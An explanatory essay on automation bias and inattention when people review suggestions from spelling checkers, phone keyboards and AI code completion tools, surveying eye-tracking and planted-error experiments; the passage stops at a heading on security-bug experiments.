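# Autocomplete and inattention: how suggested code and text are skimmed and errors missed

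## What the worry is and what would have to be true

Suggestion tools offer a person code or text, from a single corrected word to a whole file, which the person can accept, edit or reject. Someone who used to write a sentence or a function now decides whether a suggested one will do. The worry is that people skim suggestions without working out what each part says or does, and that mistakes then survive into finished programs, letters and records.

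Researchers studying pilots and plant operators had a similar worry decades before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research.

### From underlined words to whole pull requests

A spelling checker takes over very little of the writer's work. The writer composes every sentence, and the program underlines any word not in its dictionary. Even so, it changes proofreading a little, because a writer who sees no underlines may stop checking. A checker that uses only a dictionary will miss "form" typed for "from", since both are words.

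Inline completions are suggestions that appear in grey at the cursor while the user types. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a manual page for the code editor Visual Studio Code, describes how they work with Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A completion may finish the current line or supply a new block of code. Tab accepts it, Escape dismisses it, and other keys accept only the next word or line. A related feature proposes a change elsewhere in the file, based on what the programmer has just edited. Pressing Tab once jumps to the proposed change, and pressing it again accepts it. By default, the editor adds no delay before showing a suggestion, so one can appear before the programmer has decided what the line should do.

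Reading a single suggested line takes about as much effort as typing it would have, but when the suggestion is a block of thirty lines, reading is most of the work that remains. The same is true when an email program drafts a whole reply.

An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps from a written instruction, so the user writes almost nothing except the request. A coding agent edits the files itself and then usually submits a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same code) into another, and lists catching bugs early among its purposes. In code review, someone other than the author of a change then reads it before the project adopts it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mentions that review is also used to pass on knowledge,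 bring in new team members and keep a team aware of what is changing.

GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that Copilot's agent no longer has to open a pull request. It can work on a branch while the user looks at the diff (the lines that changed) and asks for another attempt. This adds a round of checking before colleagues see anything.

It also makes it unclear who the author is. The person who gave the agent its task wrote none of the code, but asked for it and may have steered it through several drafts. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* does not count that person's own approval of the agent's pull request, so another reviewer has to approve it. Researchers have no such rule, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is defensible to class the person as either an independent reviewer or an author checking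 their own work.

### A missing equals sign

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants a list of the orders placed between two dates. She types a comment and the function's opening line, and autocomplete suggests the next line in grey.

```
// Orders placed from start to end, both days included
function ordersInRange(orders, start, end) {
  return orders.filter(o => o.date >= start && o.date < end);
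}
```

The dates are whole days. If she asks for orders from 1 March to 31 March, she gets only those up to and including 30 March, because the second comparison is "less than" (`<`) where she meant "less than or equal" (`<=`).

Almost everything the programmer can check at a glance is correct. The suggested line uses the right names and tests both ends of the range, and the code runs without errors. The form is also familiar, because many programs deliberately treat the end of a range as the first day *not* included, and this exact line would be correct in them. It is wrong here only because it doesn't match the comment. To see the mistake, the programmer has to consider what happens to an order dated 31 March, and nothing on the screen prompts her to do so. The mistake is also easy to miss later, because the program doesn't crash and the monthly total is only slightly too low.

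If the rest of the file already contains the same slip, Copilot may repeat it, because it uses the existing code as context. Visual Studio Code's manual warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code as well as useful patterns. The new line would then match its neighbours, and a reader could easily take the match as a sign that it is right. Real tools often handle this kind of code. GitHub's guide to code suggestions uses a function that counts the days between two dates as its standard demonstration, and the function's opening line leaves open whether the end date counts.

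### Words from the control room and the cockpit

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where automatic controllers ran the process and an operator watched. She complained that designers install the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job. She argued that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. She doubted the classic remedy of making them keep a log, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

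This reduced monitoring of a system that usually works is called complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links it to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. That description fits a programmer who is deep in a problem while completions keep appearing well, but it fits someone who sits down only to review an agent's pull request less well, unless many more are waiting for review.

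Automation bias, a wider term, means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "the computer has flagged nothing, so nothing is wrong".

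Two kinds of error follow from it, and Skitka defines both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person does what the aid proposes without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. Pressing Tab on the date function is a commission error. If an AI reviewer later comments on other parts of the file but not on that line, and a colleague skips the line for that reason, the colleague makes an omission error.

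People also miss problems without an automated aid, so showing that the aid caused a miss requires a comparison with unaided people. Skitka's simulated flights included one. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and half had none. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. Both groups faced the same six silent events, so the unaided group's results showed how often people miss such events anyway. A study of code suggestions needs a similar comparison to distinguish the tool's effect from ordinary human oversight.

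The analogy with flying is imperfect, because a pilot who doubts the computer can look at a gauge, while a programmer who doubts a suggestion must reason through the code or run it. Similarly, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This is part of a hypothesis about when AI helps doctors. If it also holds for code, careful checking uses up a good part of the effort that the suggestion saved, so programmers will naturally be tempted to skimp on it.

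### Not looking, not understanding, not objecting

People use "automation bias" and "not paying attention" for at least three different failures. The date function can go wrong through any of them.

The programmer may press Tab while thinking about the next line and never look at the comparison. She may read the whole line and recognise it as a date filter without working out what it does on the last day. Or she may understand that the line leaves out 31 March but defer to the tool, assuming it is following a convention she doesn't know about.

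The accepted code is identical in all three cases, so a record of what people accept cannot distinguish them. Skitka faced the same difficulty with commission errors, since people might have failed to check the other instruments, or checked them and discounted what they saw. She therefore designed a task that removed the need to check. Participants read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They were told how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to shut down. If they still systematically favoured the computer, lack of information could not be the reason.

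The remedy depends on why someone missed the error. Making people pause over a suggestion may help if they were not looking. It does little for someone who looked but did not understand. Working through a test case, such as an order on 31 March, would help that person more. Someone who defers to the tool needs a better idea of how often it is wrong.

### Four claims

The step from "people now check instead of writing" to "more errors survive" needs four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

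1. People examine suggested material less closely than material they produce themselves.
2. When they examine it less, they miss more errors.
3. Errors in fluent output are harder to see than errors in rough work.
4. Later checks do not catch what the user missed.

An eye tracker, a camera system that records where on the screen a person is looking, can help show whether people examine suggestions less closely. A reader's gaze alternates between pauses on one spot, called fixations, and jumps between spots, called saccades. The total time of the fixations on a piece of code measures how long a person examined it. Short saccades suggest close reading, and long ones suggest scanning. Neither measure shows whether the person understood the code. A long fixation can mean careful thought, confusion or a wandering mind, and Bainbridge's operators presumably looked at the numbers they wrote down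 but did not take in. The choice of comparison also matters. Writing a line forces some examination of it, because whoever types `<` has to choose that symbol. Reading a colleague's code forces no such choice, so a study that compares AI code with a colleague's code tests something different from one that compares it with the reader's own.

To find out whether people miss more errors when they examine code or text less closely, researchers plant mistakes in it and count how many go unnoticed. Less reading time does not always mean more missed errors. An experienced programmer may go straight to the comparison signs in a date function and find the mistake in two seconds, while a novice reads every word and finds nothing. Researchers also have to decide how many errors to plant. Bainbridge discussed the popular idea of keeping operators alert by giving them more events to notice, and warned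 that they would stop trusting the system if the extra events were computer failures. An experiment with a mistake on every page may likewise make participants lose trust and check harder than they would at work.

The claim about fluency depends most on the tools being AI. In human work, polish and correctness tend to go together, since a person who was confused about the dates will often write clumsy code. A language model can produce equally tidy code whether the logic is right or wrong, so the reader loses that clue. Agarwal and colleagues found this argument among practitioners when they analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. They call this quality "surface plausibility" and theorise that it makes reviewers look less deeply. They also found developers who read every line of AI code because they distrust it. Their theory includes both effects, and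 they offer it for others to test. Another part of the worry is that no human formed the design, so a reviewer has nobody to ask why the range stops where it does and has to work out the code's purpose before judging the code against it. Sánchez regards the medical version of the fluency claim, that assured language makes automation bias more likely, as plausible but untested in the studies the review covers.

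An error may still be caught after the user accepts the suggestion. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists the information available to a reviewer, including the description and discussion, the history of the change, and a tab of checks with the results of automated tests and builds. Any of these might expose the missing day. A test with an order on 31 March would expose it, but a test that uses only mid-month orders will pass, and so may a test that the same tool wrote by following the same faulty line. The checks may also not have run, because when Copilot's agent adds changes to a pull request, GitHub by default holds back the project's automated workflows until a person approves them. A human reviewer may see passing tests and a colleague's name and assume that someone has already read the change closely. Text usually has fewer safeguards than code, since a letter has no test suite and the next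 person to read it is often its recipient.

Even all four claims together would not prove that suggestion tools leave more errors behind. Suppose a programmer makes ten mistakes in a thousand lines of her own code and finds six, so four remain. A tool makes five in a thousand lines and she finds only two, so three remain. Fewer mistakes remain in the tool's code, even though she finds a smaller share of them. But if the tool also leads her to produce three thousand lines in the time she used to spend on one thousand, nine mistakes remain instead of four. A planted-error experiment measures the share of mistakes that people find. Other evidence is needed to show how many mistakes the tool makes and how much more code or text people produce with it.

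## Spelling checkers: good proofreaders lose their advantage

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used a business letter and Microsoft Word to test whether a checking tool makes people check less for themselves. *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor* (Galletta, Everard and colleagues, 2003) reported a first stage with 33 undergraduates. By 2005 the team had added 32 graduate students, and the results from all 65 participants are clearer.

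Each student edited the same letter in Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them, marking suspected mistakes with coloured wavy lines, and off for the other 28. The team also obtained the students' admissions-test scores and split undergraduates and graduates separately at the median (570 on the verbal SAT for the undergraduates). This gave 33 strong writers and 32 weak ones, though "weak" is relative, since all were university students.

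### Fifteen traps in one letter

The researchers planted 15 items in the letter: five errors that Word underlined, five correct items that it underlined as wrong, and five errors that it missed. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* quotes a sentence with two of them: "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated "Bales" as a plural because it ends in "s", and suggested changing "has" to "have". It did not underline "rolls", which is a word but should have been "roles".

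| What the letter contained | What Word did | How a student could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary error | Underlined it | Leave it uncorrected |
| Correct text, such as "Bales has" | Underlined it and suggested "have" | Accept the change (a commission error) |
| An error made of real words, such as "role-out" | Nothing | Leave it uncorrected because nothing marks it (an omission error) |

The checker worked as intended on the errors that Word underlined. Without it, weak writers left far more of these errors in the letter than strong writers did. Both groups left fewer when they used the checker, and the gap between them closed.

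Strong and weak writers did about equally well on the correct passages with the checker off, and both did far worse with it on, because they followed Word's wrong underlines and changed good text. Verbal ability gave no measurable protection, and the graduate students fared no better than the undergraduates. Yet half of the planned underlines were wrong, so an attentive student had plenty of evidence that Word was unreliable. One bad change can also lead to another. The researchers give the example of "Multiple regression was run", where Word suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word then underlines "was" and suggests "were". The resulting sentence is grammatical but has a different meaning, and no underline remains to mark the error.

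Word missed some errors in the letter, such as "Go ahead with the complete role-out." To catch this one, a student had to think about the meaning and notice that the writer wanted "roll". Without the checker, strong writers were the best at finding such errors. With it, they left about twice as many in the letter and did no better than weak writers. The researchers reported that weak writers also did worse with the checker. They were surprised by the strong writers' results because they had expected the software to mislead mainly weak writers.

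### Why strong writers missed "role-out"

Strong writers using the checker plainly knew enough to correct "role-out", since strong writers without it found more errors of that kind. The team believes those with the checker trusted it too much and were glad to avoid the effort of hunting for errors themselves, but the experiment measured neither trust nor effort. Dealing with ten underlines may also have taken up attention that students would otherwise have given to the rest of the page.

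The wrong underlines suggest a different failure. A student who changed "has" to "have" had presumably looked at the phrase, because Word had underlined it, and then deferred to the software or doubted his or her own grammar. So some people probably made mistakes on the letter because they did not look, and others because they looked and gave way. Indifference is a less likely explanation, at least among the undergraduates, because CBS News reported that they expected credit based on how well they did, although all received the same credit in the end.

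The experiment was small, with 65 students split across four combinations of ability and software. Each student saw only five items of each kind, in a letter someone else had written. The one-page letter also contained fifteen traps, far more than most letters do. Bainbridge's warning about extra failures suggests that so many traps should have made students suspicious, so the checker might do more harm in an ordinary letter, where it is usually right.

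We also can't tell from the experiment whether the checker improved the letter overall, because the team chose to plant equal numbers of the three kinds of error, and a different mix would change the total. A checker helps a lot if someone types quickly and makes many slips like "teh", but it helps little, and may do harm, if their mistakes are mostly real words in the wrong place.

Early reports of the experiment show that such totals are unreliable. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) and CBS News both described 33 undergraduates. Strong writers averaged five errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weak writers averaged 12.3 and 17. These figures became the basis for the popular claim that spell-check makes everyone worse. The letter had only 15 planted items, so the figures cannot be simple counts of those items, and they may include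 mistakes that students introduced. In a January 2003 paper, apparently about the same 33 students, Galletta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the checker generally improved performance and helped those with better English more. The later results for each kind of item are more reliable than either total.

### Revising the argument as well as the spelling

A checker might also harm writing by drawing the writer's attention away from the argument and toward commas. Figueredo and Varnhagen (2006) tested this in *Spelling and grammar checkers* with another 65 students (25 freshmen, 20 English majors and 20 graduate students). Each student revised two unfamiliar essays containing planted surface errors and content problems, one with spelling and grammar checkers and the other with a dictionary. The checkers helped students correct surface errors and did not affect their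 other revisions.

The two experiments looked for harm in different aspects of writing, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Pittsburgh one. Because a spelling checker is meant to find spelling mistakes, a writer can easily assume that a line with no underlines has none. Nobody expects Word 2003 to underline a weak argument, so the writer has as much reason as before to read the argument critically. If this explanation is right, a tool makes people check less carefully mainly for the kinds of mistake they believe it covers. Two small experiments are weak evidence for that, but it would matter a good deal for AI writing tools, since a chatbot will offer to improve an argument as readily as the spelling.

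The better surface corrections are also consistent with the Pittsburgh result. A student who fixes ten underlined errors but overlooks two unmarked ones may still finish with a cleaner essay than a student who has to look everything up.

McCarthy, Roscoe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated writing evaluation*, tested the distraction idea on people revising their own work. They asked 119 high-school students to write six persuasive essays in a tutoring program, with 25 minutes for each draft and ten for revision. After each draft, the program gave everyone advice on strategy, such as how to build a conclusion. Half of the students could also click buttons to underline spelling and grammar errors. If checkers distract writers with trivia, those students should have made less use of the strategy advice.

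Trained raters found no difference in overall quality between essays written with and without the checkers. Students with the buttons improved slightly more during revision on mechanics, word choice, voice and conclusions. On the first draft of the first essay, before any strategy advice, the checkers made no detectable difference even to mechanics. The raters scored broad qualities and did not count the errors that the checker had missed, so they could have overlooked a "role-out" effect. The buttons may also have helped, because they let students read the draft before running the check, whereas Word underlines errors during typing.

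Even young children can use a spell checker with some judgement. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers worried that children would simply pick the first suggestion in the list. In two tests on misspellings by pupils with learning disabilities, the right word had come first only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Figueredo (2006), in *Children’s use of the spell checker during the composing process*, had fourth- and sixth-grade children write a story and correct it. When they used the spell checker, they mostly chose the right word wherever it appeared in the list. But they had an underline to mark the error and a list that made them compare alternatives, and children get neither when the checker misses an error.

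### Newer writing aids

Word 2003 relied on a dictionary and fixed grammar rules. Tools built on language models use the surrounding sentence, so they would normally correct "role-out" and leave "Bales has" alone. Their mistakes are more likely to resemble "Multiple regressions were run", a smooth sentence that no longer means what the writer intended. We can therefore learn little about a current tool from the error counts in the Pittsburgh letter. People might still divide the work between themselves and the software in the same way.

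The closest newer experiments instead measure how readily people accept advice about language. *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bath (2022), describes five of them. Participants judged which of two similar sentences was better, or whether a single sentence was correct, while an imperfect aid displayed an answer and the estimated chance that the answer was right. They accepted more advice from a more reliable aid, even though nobody told them how well it was performing. They also underused a highly reliable aid, turning down advice that would have improved their results.

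A later Bath experiment with a fictional text-editing aid, *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), again found that participants' acceptance of advice depended on the aid's reliability. Acceptance also varied with how much they already trusted similar systems. Participants overestimated how often their judgements were right.

These experiments do not repeat the Pittsburgh result, and the underuse partly goes against it. Participants had to judge each item, so they could not skip the unmarked parts of a page, and they relied too much on their own opinion, at least when the aid was very good. This makes it more likely that strong writers missed "role-out" because they had stopped searching, and less likely that they trusted computers in general. It does not explain why the Pittsburgh students accepted so many wrong corrections. They may have done so because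 ignoring Word's advice leaves a wavy line on the screen, while accepting it removes the line.

To find out whether AI grammar tools have the same effect as older spelling checkers, researchers would have to plant errors that a current tool misses and count how many of those errors people find with and without it. Neither the Bath experiments nor the essay study by McCarthy and colleagues did this.

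### Word suggestions on a phone

Researchers who study phone keyboards have recorded where people look, which the spelling-checker experiments did not. A phone keyboard typically shows a short row of suggested words above the keys and updates it with every letter. Typists already know which word they want, so they only have to compare each suggestion with that word.

Typists check word suggestions very often but usually choose none of them. Li and Feit (2025), in *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, tracked the eyes of people who regularly use suggestions as they copied and composed text on their own phones. In 68 per cent of checks, the typist looked at the list and picked nothing. Poor suggestions accounted for only about half of these failures. In 43.6 per cent of cases, typists looked at the correct word but still typed it out themselves, perhaps because they were typing faster than they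 were reading the suggestions.

Li and Feit (2026) report in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* that, on average, typists looked at the suggestion list during 56 per cent of words but picked a suggestion for only 18 per cent. They spent a fifth of their viewing time on the list, which saved them 14 per cent of their keystrokes. Picking a word can take up to three times as long as pressing a key, so it saves time only when typing the remaining letters would take longer. Typists also lose time when they check the list and pick nothing.

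Other experiments also found that suggestions often slow people down. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), researchers showed suggestions always, never, or only when the program rated them likely enough to be right. The more often suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked the keyboard, but the more slowly they typed. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, an analysis of 15,162 people typing on mobile devices, found that slower typists use suggestions more and lose further speed by doing so. However, very accurate suggestions can speed up typing on phones and tablets.

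Better suggestions may also encourage people to look at them too often. Li and Feit built a simulated typist that learns when to look at the list of suggestions. As they made the suggestions more accurate, it used them more but also made more fruitless checks, and the best balance came at an accuracy of around 60 to 70 per cent. Real typists might adapt differently than the simulated one.

These studies measure time more than mistakes, so they cannot show whether suggestions leave more errors in the text. When the suggestions are single words, people look at them constantly and reject most of them, which is evidence against the idea that people simply accept whatever appears.

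Looking at a suggestion can also take very little time. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tested inline completions on a computer keyboard with nine people. A glance took about 10 milliseconds when the suggestion matched what the person was typing and about 50 when it did not, regardless of the suggestion's length. But the participants were typing sentences the researchers had given them, so they only had to see whether the words matched. A programmer who sees a completion before deciding what the line should do has no intended code to compare it with.

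## Code completions: what eye tracking shows programmers look at

Eye tracking shows that programmers only glance at a typical code completion or don't look at it at all. They reject most of the completions they see, as typists do with suggested words. It is less clear how many bugs they miss in the completions they accept.

### Minesweeper with Copilot and with a partner

In an early experiment reported in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) asked 21 computer science students to program Minesweeper in Python. Each student worked for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. In the sessions with a partner, the two each typed for ten minutes while the other watched. The order varied at random. Some recordings of students with glasses were unusable, which left 15 students for the gaze analysis.

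Al Madi's software divided the code on the screen into tokens, the smallest units of a program, such as a name, a number or a `<`. It then matched each fixation to the token under it.

| Average per token | With Copilot | Typing, partner watching | Watching partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total looking time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Length of first fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

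With Copilot, the students looked at each token for 16 per cent less time than when they typed beside a partner, and 12 per cent less than when they watched one. Most of the difference came from fewer fixations, since each was only slightly shorter. Al Madi concluded that programmers pay less visual attention to code that a model generated, and warned of automation bias.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. They come from comparing whole sessions, and the code on screen in a Copilot session included lines the student had typed, so the gap for Copilot's own lines could be larger or smaller than 12 to 16 per cent. The differences are statistically significant, but presumably because the test included very many tokens, all from the same 15 people.

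The experiment also had no equivalent of Skitka's unaided group, because students without Copilot worked with a partner. A partner who asks what a line does makes both people look at it again. The difference in looking time may therefore come from partners making students look longer, rather than from Copilot making them look less.

The amount of code may also matter. In equal time, the students produced an average of 19 lines with Copilot, compared with 11 when typing and 15 when watching. The difference did not meet Al Madi's threshold for significance, but if it is real, students had more code to look at with Copilot and less time for each token.

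It seems unlikely that the difference arose because Copilot's code was easier to read. Al Madi had five programmers rate the readability of 20 snippets without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 4, Copilot's code averaged 2.1, the same as code from the watching sessions and slightly below the 2.4 for code from the typing sessions. Copilot's code also scored as harder to understand on a standard formula for code difficulty.

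How code appears on screen also affects gaze. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, showed 53 people short Java programs either complete from the start or revealed bit by bit. People made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually. Copilot's code appears all at once, while a partner's appears as the partner types it, so this difference, rather than trust, may explain some of the differences in Al Madi's table. It can't be the main explanation, though, because it would lead to more fixations with Copilot, and Al Madi found fewer.

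Later research partly supports Al Madi's interpretation. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), students in Bari and Copenhagen programmed both with and without an AI assistant, which is closer to the comparison that the Minesweeper experiment lacked. With the assistant, a ratio of two kinds of brain wave was lower in the first task only, and students blinked more in the second task only. Both changes are consistent with lower mental engagement, but neither heart rate nor skin conductance differed between the two conditions. Students may also have been less engaged because the assistant wrote code for them, in which case the lower engagement would not show how well they checked that code.

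The Decoder's *Programmers using AI ask fewer questions and may learn less deeply* describes an experiment at Saarland University in which 12 students worked in pairs and seven each worked with an AI. The pairs asked more questions, and many of the students with an AI accepted its code because they assumed it was right. This fits Al Madi's result, but the experiment has the same weakness, since the students in pairs had someone to talk to.

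### Half the suggestions go unseen

In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed and logged the suggestions that appeared. The researchers followed individual suggestions instead of averaging over a session. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They spent about 0.9 seconds on each one they did look at and used fewer than 25 per cent of those, or fewer than 13 of every 100 suggestions shown.

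This is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmers accept whatever is suggested in grey. It also means that most suggestions pose no risk of a bug, because they are never accepted. But Alakmeh and colleagues worry that even a brief look at a suggestion interrupts the developer's work.

Both percentages need some care. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) note in *PosEyeDOM*, which describes their software for logging suggestions, that inline suggestions appear and disappear quickly, so some of the unseen half may have vanished before anyone could look. According to Taremeh's documentation for *PosEyeDOM*, the software counts a suggestion as accepted only if its exact text ends up in the file. If the eye-tracking study used the same rule, it would have counted a developer who took only the first few words of a suggestion as not having used it.

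At the fixation lengths Al Madi recorded, a programmer can make about three fixations in 0.9 seconds. Su and colleagues put ordinary silent reading at 200 to 340 milliseconds per token, so someone reading at that pace would read three or four tokens in that time. The faulty line in the date function has 20 tokens, counting brackets and dots.

Su and colleagues explain, however, that experienced programmers jump to the parts that carry most meaning and recognise familiar patterns as wholes, rather than reading token by token. In 0.9 seconds, the programmer at the online shop could easily see that the line is a date filter and reject it if she wanted something else, but she would be unlikely to work out what happens to an order dated 31 March.

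A glance at a suggestion is more useful if the programmer already knows what she wants to write. Burelli and colleagues describe a study of 20 Copilot users by Barke and colleagues, who identified two ways of working. In "acceleration", the programmer knows what to write and uses the tool for speed. In "exploration", she is uncertain and uses suggestions as a starting point. A programmer who is accelerating can compare the suggestion with the line she has in mind and may well notice if it lacks the `<=` she intended, whereas one who is exploring has no line to compare it with.

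Programmers learn less from a glance at a longer suggestion. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), a paper on how AI tools can reduce productivity, describes long, multi-line suggestions as particularly distracting because they force programmers to switch between writing and reviewing. Al Madi's students sometimes had to scroll to see a whole suggestion, and some accepted suggestions with little or no inspection.

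The 0.9-second average covers all these situations and mostly describes rejections, so it does not show on its own how closely developers examined the code they kept. For example, with three rejections for every acceptance, the average would be 0.9 seconds if developers spent 0.6 seconds on each suggestion they rejected and 1.8 seconds on each one they accepted. The team has released its data and scripts as a *Replication Package* (2026), so others can examine the looks in more detail.

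Developers may also do much of their reading after they accept a suggestion. *Reading between the lines* (2024) gives two reasons. If a tool shows suggestions in a single colour, programmers may accept one just to read it with syntax highlighting. They may also accept several lines before judging them together when a tool offers only one line at a time.

According to Burelli and colleagues' summary, the same research found that developers spent 22.4 per cent of their time verifying suggestions. That is more than 13 minutes in every hour, or about 900 looks of 0.9 seconds each. The two studies observed different people, but presumably nobody looks at 900 suggestions an hour, so much of the checking must happen outside the first glance. Studies that measure only the time before acceptance will miss this checking.

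### Do quick looks let bugs through?

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year Java course a tool called Clover, which offered one-line completions as Copilot does. Clover occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as `count--` (subtract one) where the student needed `count++` (add one). The students did not know that it would do this. Those who accepted such a line unchanged failed what the researchers call an attention check.

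Clover had no eye tracker, so it recorded how long each suggestion was on the screen before the student did anything. Students who waited longer on average tended to fail fewer checks. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.26, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that longer waits always went with fewer failed checks. With 55 students, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 20.

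The average wait was 12.2 seconds, more than ten times as long as the looks that Alakmeh and colleagues measured. A suggestion can stay on the screen while the student thinks, rereads the assignment or looks away. Time on screen is therefore a poor substitute for looking time, which could matter more than the weak correlation suggests.

Hutchison and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.73, between how often students accepted suggestions with Tab and how often they failed the checks. Part of this correlation doesn't reflect inattention, because students could fail a check only by accepting a wrong line, and anyone who accepted every suggestion would accept the wrong ones too.

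Students who failed more checks passed only slightly fewer tests on their final code (a correlation of −0.17). Those who ran their code more often tended to act on suggestions faster, and they also failed more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find out whether they worked. Such a student might accept `count--`, see the wrong total when the program runs, and fix it.

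Weaker students may have more trouble than these averages suggest. Hutchison and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Prather and colleagues in which less prepared students using Copilot were often misled and struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Looking at the suggestions for longer would not necessarily have helped them.

Experiments on reading code in general also give reason to be careful about inferring missed bugs from gaze. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review fixes to a Java charting program, with each fix labelled as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The label changed how the students distributed their attention over the code but did not significantly affect how well they did. Su and colleagues cite a similar result, in which changing a code editor's background styling altered where novices looked but not how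 much they understood. A label naming an AI can also affect gaze, as in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), where reviewers spent longer on code that carried one.

With a few dozen participants, these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect, so they don't prove that gaze is irrelevant to finding bugs. But they mean that nobody can convert Al Madi's 12 to 16 per cent into a number of missed bugs. Al Madi did not plant any errors or count the ones students overlooked.

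### When a glance is enough

Even if skimming does let some bugs through, it may be a sensible use of time. A programmer who studied every suggestion closely would lose much of the time that the tool saves her. Careful reading is worth the trouble when

p × d × c > t

Here p is the chance that the suggestion contains a bug, and d is how much careful reading adds to the chance of catching it compared with a glance. The working time lost to a missed bug is c, and the extra time that careful reading takes is t. The rule matters only for suggestions the programmer is inclined to accept, since she can reject the others without reading further.

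Suppose p is 2 per cent and careful reading raises the chance of catching a bug from 30 to 80 per cent, so that d is 0.5. If a missed bug wastes an hour, careful reading saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or 36 seconds, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If a missed bug wastes 100 hours, careful reading is worth up to an hour.

At the other extreme, a bug in a throwaway script might take a minute to notice and fix. Careful reading then saves only 0.6 seconds on average, so a glance is enough. With the same p and d, spending five extra seconds on a line saves time on average if a bug would take more than about eight minutes to notice and fix. Noticing and tracing the missing day in the shop's monthly total, then correcting the reports, would surely take longer than that.

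The hour in the second example is an upper limit, and is far too long to spend on a single line. Programmers tend to find most of the bugs they will catch early in their reading. Suppose the first ten seconds of careful reading add 40 percentage points to the chance of catching a bug, and the next ten seconds add another 10. If a missed bug loses the programmer an hour, the first ten seconds save about 29 seconds on average and the next ten save only seven, so she should stop after the first ten. If it loses her 100 hours, the second ten seconds save 12 minutes and she should keep reading. If she reads the line without understanding it, d is close to zero, and extra time is wasted however many hours a missed bug would lose her.

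The rule justifies a lot of skimming, but it assumes that the person who decides how long to read also deals with the mistakes. The programmer saves time by skimming, while an accountant may have to hunt for the missing orders, or another developer may have to find the fault months later. Al Madi notes that defects are significantly more expensive to fix when found late in development. If a mistake wastes an hour and only a tenth of that is the programmer's time, careful reading is worth 3.6 seconds to her and 36 seconds to the company. A reasonable choice for her can therefore be too little reading for the company. A developer who maintains her own code and is called when it breaks has more reason to read carefully.

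She also doesn't know p for the line in front of her. Suppose nine out of ten suggestions are routine and have a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a bug, while the rest are risky and have a 19 per cent chance. The average is still about 2 per cent. If a missed bug loses her an hour, careful reading saves her, on average, less than two seconds for a routine suggestion and nearly six minutes for a risky one. If she could tell the two kinds apart, she would be right to skim the routine ones, which make up 90 per cent of the total.

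The date filter is dangerous because it looks routine. To skim safely, the programmer has to decide at first glance whether she wants the line and whether it needs a closer look. The second decision is difficult when the faulty line is as tidy as a correct one. Experience may not teach her to make it better. If 2 per cent of the suggestions she accepts contain bugs, she has few mistakes to learn from, and the effects of each may appear weeks later in a report she never sees.

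## Security bugs in finished programs: two experiments that disagree

In 2022, two teams tested whether code suggestions lead to more security bugs in finished programs. Each had some people program with an assistant and others without one, then counted the security bugs in what they handed in. One team found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, while the other found little or no harm. Both used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, so their figures apply to tools that are long out of date.

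Security bugs are a hard test of how well people check code, because the faulty program usually works for ordinary users and fails only when someone attacks it. A student who accepts `count--` sees a wrong total when the program runs, but running a program doesn't reveal a weak cipher.

### Five short tasks

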